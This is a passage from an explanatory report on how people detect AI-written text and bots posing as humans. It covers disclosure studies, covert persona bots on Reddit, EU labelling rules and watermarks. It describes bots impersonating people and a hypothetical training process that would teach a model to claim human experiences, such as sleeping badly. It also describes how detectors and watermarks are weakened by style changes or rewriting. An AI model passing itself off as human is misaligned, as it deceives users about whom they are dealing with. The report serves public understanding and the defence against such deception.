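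Research on public health messages offers similar evidence. In *The disclosure dilemma* (2025), 1,500 people read these messages, and those who weren't told that AI had written them didn't suspect it. Readers who were told at the start found the messages less credible and remembered 17% less of them. Telling readers afterwards substantially damaged their trust in the source.

The penalty for admitting AI use varies a good deal. Nakano, Takezawa and Matulic (2025), in *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship*, found the largest drops in social and personal writing. In *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*, patients' satisfaction fell only slightly, from 82% for messages labelled as human to 78% for those labelled as AI. *Writing with AI boosts trust-building efficiency* found in two experiments with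 real money that disclosing AI help mostly didn't reduce trust. People probably mind more when the message is supposed to show that the sender cares.

### Bots that pose as people

An operator who passes a bot off as a person has to keep up the pretence while others ask questions. Turing tests show that a model with a persona can keep it up for at least 15 minutes with strangers. The Personal Imitation Game adds some evidence about friends. In that study, 14 of the 20 participants reported no suspicion, even when asked directly at the end whether any player might have been an AI.

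Bots have also posed as people outside the laboratory. In 2025 the moderators of a Reddit debating forum revealed that researchers linked to the University of Zurich had secretly run bots there under invented identities, including that of a trauma counsellor. People who run such bots have more reason to remove a chatbot's politeness than someone who wants help with an email.

### Training a model to seem human

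A model could also learn to deceive people if its training rewards it for seeming human. If raters gave higher scores to answers they thought a person had written, the model would learn whatever traits those raters associate with human writing, whether or not people write that way. It might claim to have slept badly or forgotten a password. It could do this without anyone telling it to lie, even with users who never asked it to play a human character.

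This case has much less evidence than the other two. The closest comes from part of Pagan and colleagues' study, where a program picked the most human-seeming of 20 replies. This selection is a weak form of the same pressure, since it rewards seeming human without changing the model. It typically lowered the classifier's accuracy by another 5 to 10 percentage points.

The effect was smaller than one might expect, partly because replies by the same model tend to share the same weaknesses. If a classifier missed one machine reply in five and its misses were independent, 99% of batches of 20 would contain at least one reply that got through. The program that picked the replies also used different clues from the classifier that judged them, so a reply that fooled one didn't necessarily fool the other. Training the model could go further than picking among its replies because it can change the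 weaknesses themselves.

The study doesn't show that any developer trains a chatbot this way, and ordinary post-training has mostly made models more recognisable. But a company that sells artificial companions might reward its model for keeping people talking. If people talked longer to something that seemed human, the model could learn to seem human without anyone having chosen that goal.

### Is polish an accidental safeguard?

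The polish that makes chatbots recognisable is an unintended by-product of post-training, so any protection it gives against deception could disappear once someone wants to remove it. Giving GPT-4.5 a persona was enough to make it seem more human than real people. Chakrabarty and colleagues spent a median of $81 per author on special training and on generating text with the trained model. OpenAI made the em dash a weaker clue just by responding to users' complaints.

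Most people don't bother to disguise machine-written text. Even when Tabach warned writers about a detector, most of them didn't. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 machine-written texts are undisguised, and that a detector catches 97% of those but only 3% of the other 100. It still catches 876. If software made disguise so easy that half the texts were disguised, the detector would catch 500.

Evidence of machine authorship can remain after the polish is removed. Detectors can learn from disguised text, as Pagan and colleagues' classifier did, and some cues don't depend on wording. Desai and colleagues tested stories that people had written in their own words from a model's ideas. Claude Fable 5.2 correctly attributed the ideas to AI in 98% of these stories, and it never attributed a person's ideas to AI in stories and other documents that were entirely human. Other leading models were much less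 reliable, with Gemini 4 Argon recognising only 30% of the AI ideas.

The idea of an accidental safeguard therefore describes detectors better than readers. A detector becomes less accurate when a model changes its style, at least until someone retrains it. Zhu and Molnar's participants had little protection to begin with, because they trusted a chatbot's polished emails even though no one had disguised them. Wellyanto and colleagues suggest that the remaining oddities in their system might act as "a natural brake" on secret impersonation. That would help close friends most and would hardly help strangers, who don't know how the real person writes.

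### Labels, rules and hidden marks

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to make sure people know when they are talking to an AI, unless this is obvious. This disclosure doesn't depend on anyone noticing a chatbot's style. The article also requires the makers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output so that software can recognise it, with an exception for ordinary editing help. Organisations that publish AI-written text to inform the public about matters of public interest must disclose that AI wrote it, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

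These duties began to apply on 2 August 2026. In May, EU lawmakers had provisionally agreed to give systems already on the market until 2 December to add the marks, and that deadline should also have passed. The law mainly targets companies and bot operators. It doesn't require people to label private emails or dating profiles, where Zhu and Molnar found little suspicion.

Leaving disclosure to writers has a weakness, because people who admit to using AI are often penalized for it. Writers and readers also disagree about when disclosure is needed. In *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?* (2026), readers were more likely than writers to think it necessary. When a writer had let the AI take the lead, readers saw more need for disclosure and writers saw less. But people who directly compare open and secret AI use think better of open use, according to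 PsyPost's *Study reveals a double standard in how we view AI-assisted communication*.

A label may also fail to protect people who read it. In an experiment with 1,601 Americans, *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) found that labelled messages were just as persuasive as unlabelled ones. This isn't necessarily a failure, since a good argument is still good if a machine wrote it. But although labels prevent deception about who wrote a message, they don't necessarily reduce its influence.

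Some developers have rules for the models themselves. Under Anthropic's published constitution, its Claude models must never deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks, even when a business has given them another name and personality. The rule can help someone who suspects a bot, but not people who never think to ask or who receive text that somebody copied out of a chatbot.

A *watermark* is a hidden statistical mark that a model's software adds as it writes. In a simple version, a secret key splits the possible next tokens into two halves at every step, and the software slightly favours one half. Someone with the key can count how many of a text's tokens come from the favoured halves. A person writing without the key will pick about 50% of their tokens from those halves. Fewer than one in 50,000 human texts of 200 tokens would reach 65% by chance. With only 20 tokens, about 13% would,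 so a watermark of this strength is useless for short messages.

Unlike polish, a watermark can remain when a model changes persona, because the software can add it to rude or misspelled text too. Google already uses one called SynthID in Gemini. But a watermark becomes harder to detect as people rewrite the text, and models that people run on their own computers may not have one. So finding a watermark is good evidence that a machine wrote the text, but not finding one is only weak evidence that a person did.

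Authors can also label their work as human-written. QbitAI reports that the Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, now lets any eligible author of a book published in the United States apply to put a "Human Authored" mark on the cover. The mark depends on authors telling the truth, but unlike an em dash or a typo, it is a definite claim that readers and publishers can hold them to if it proves false.
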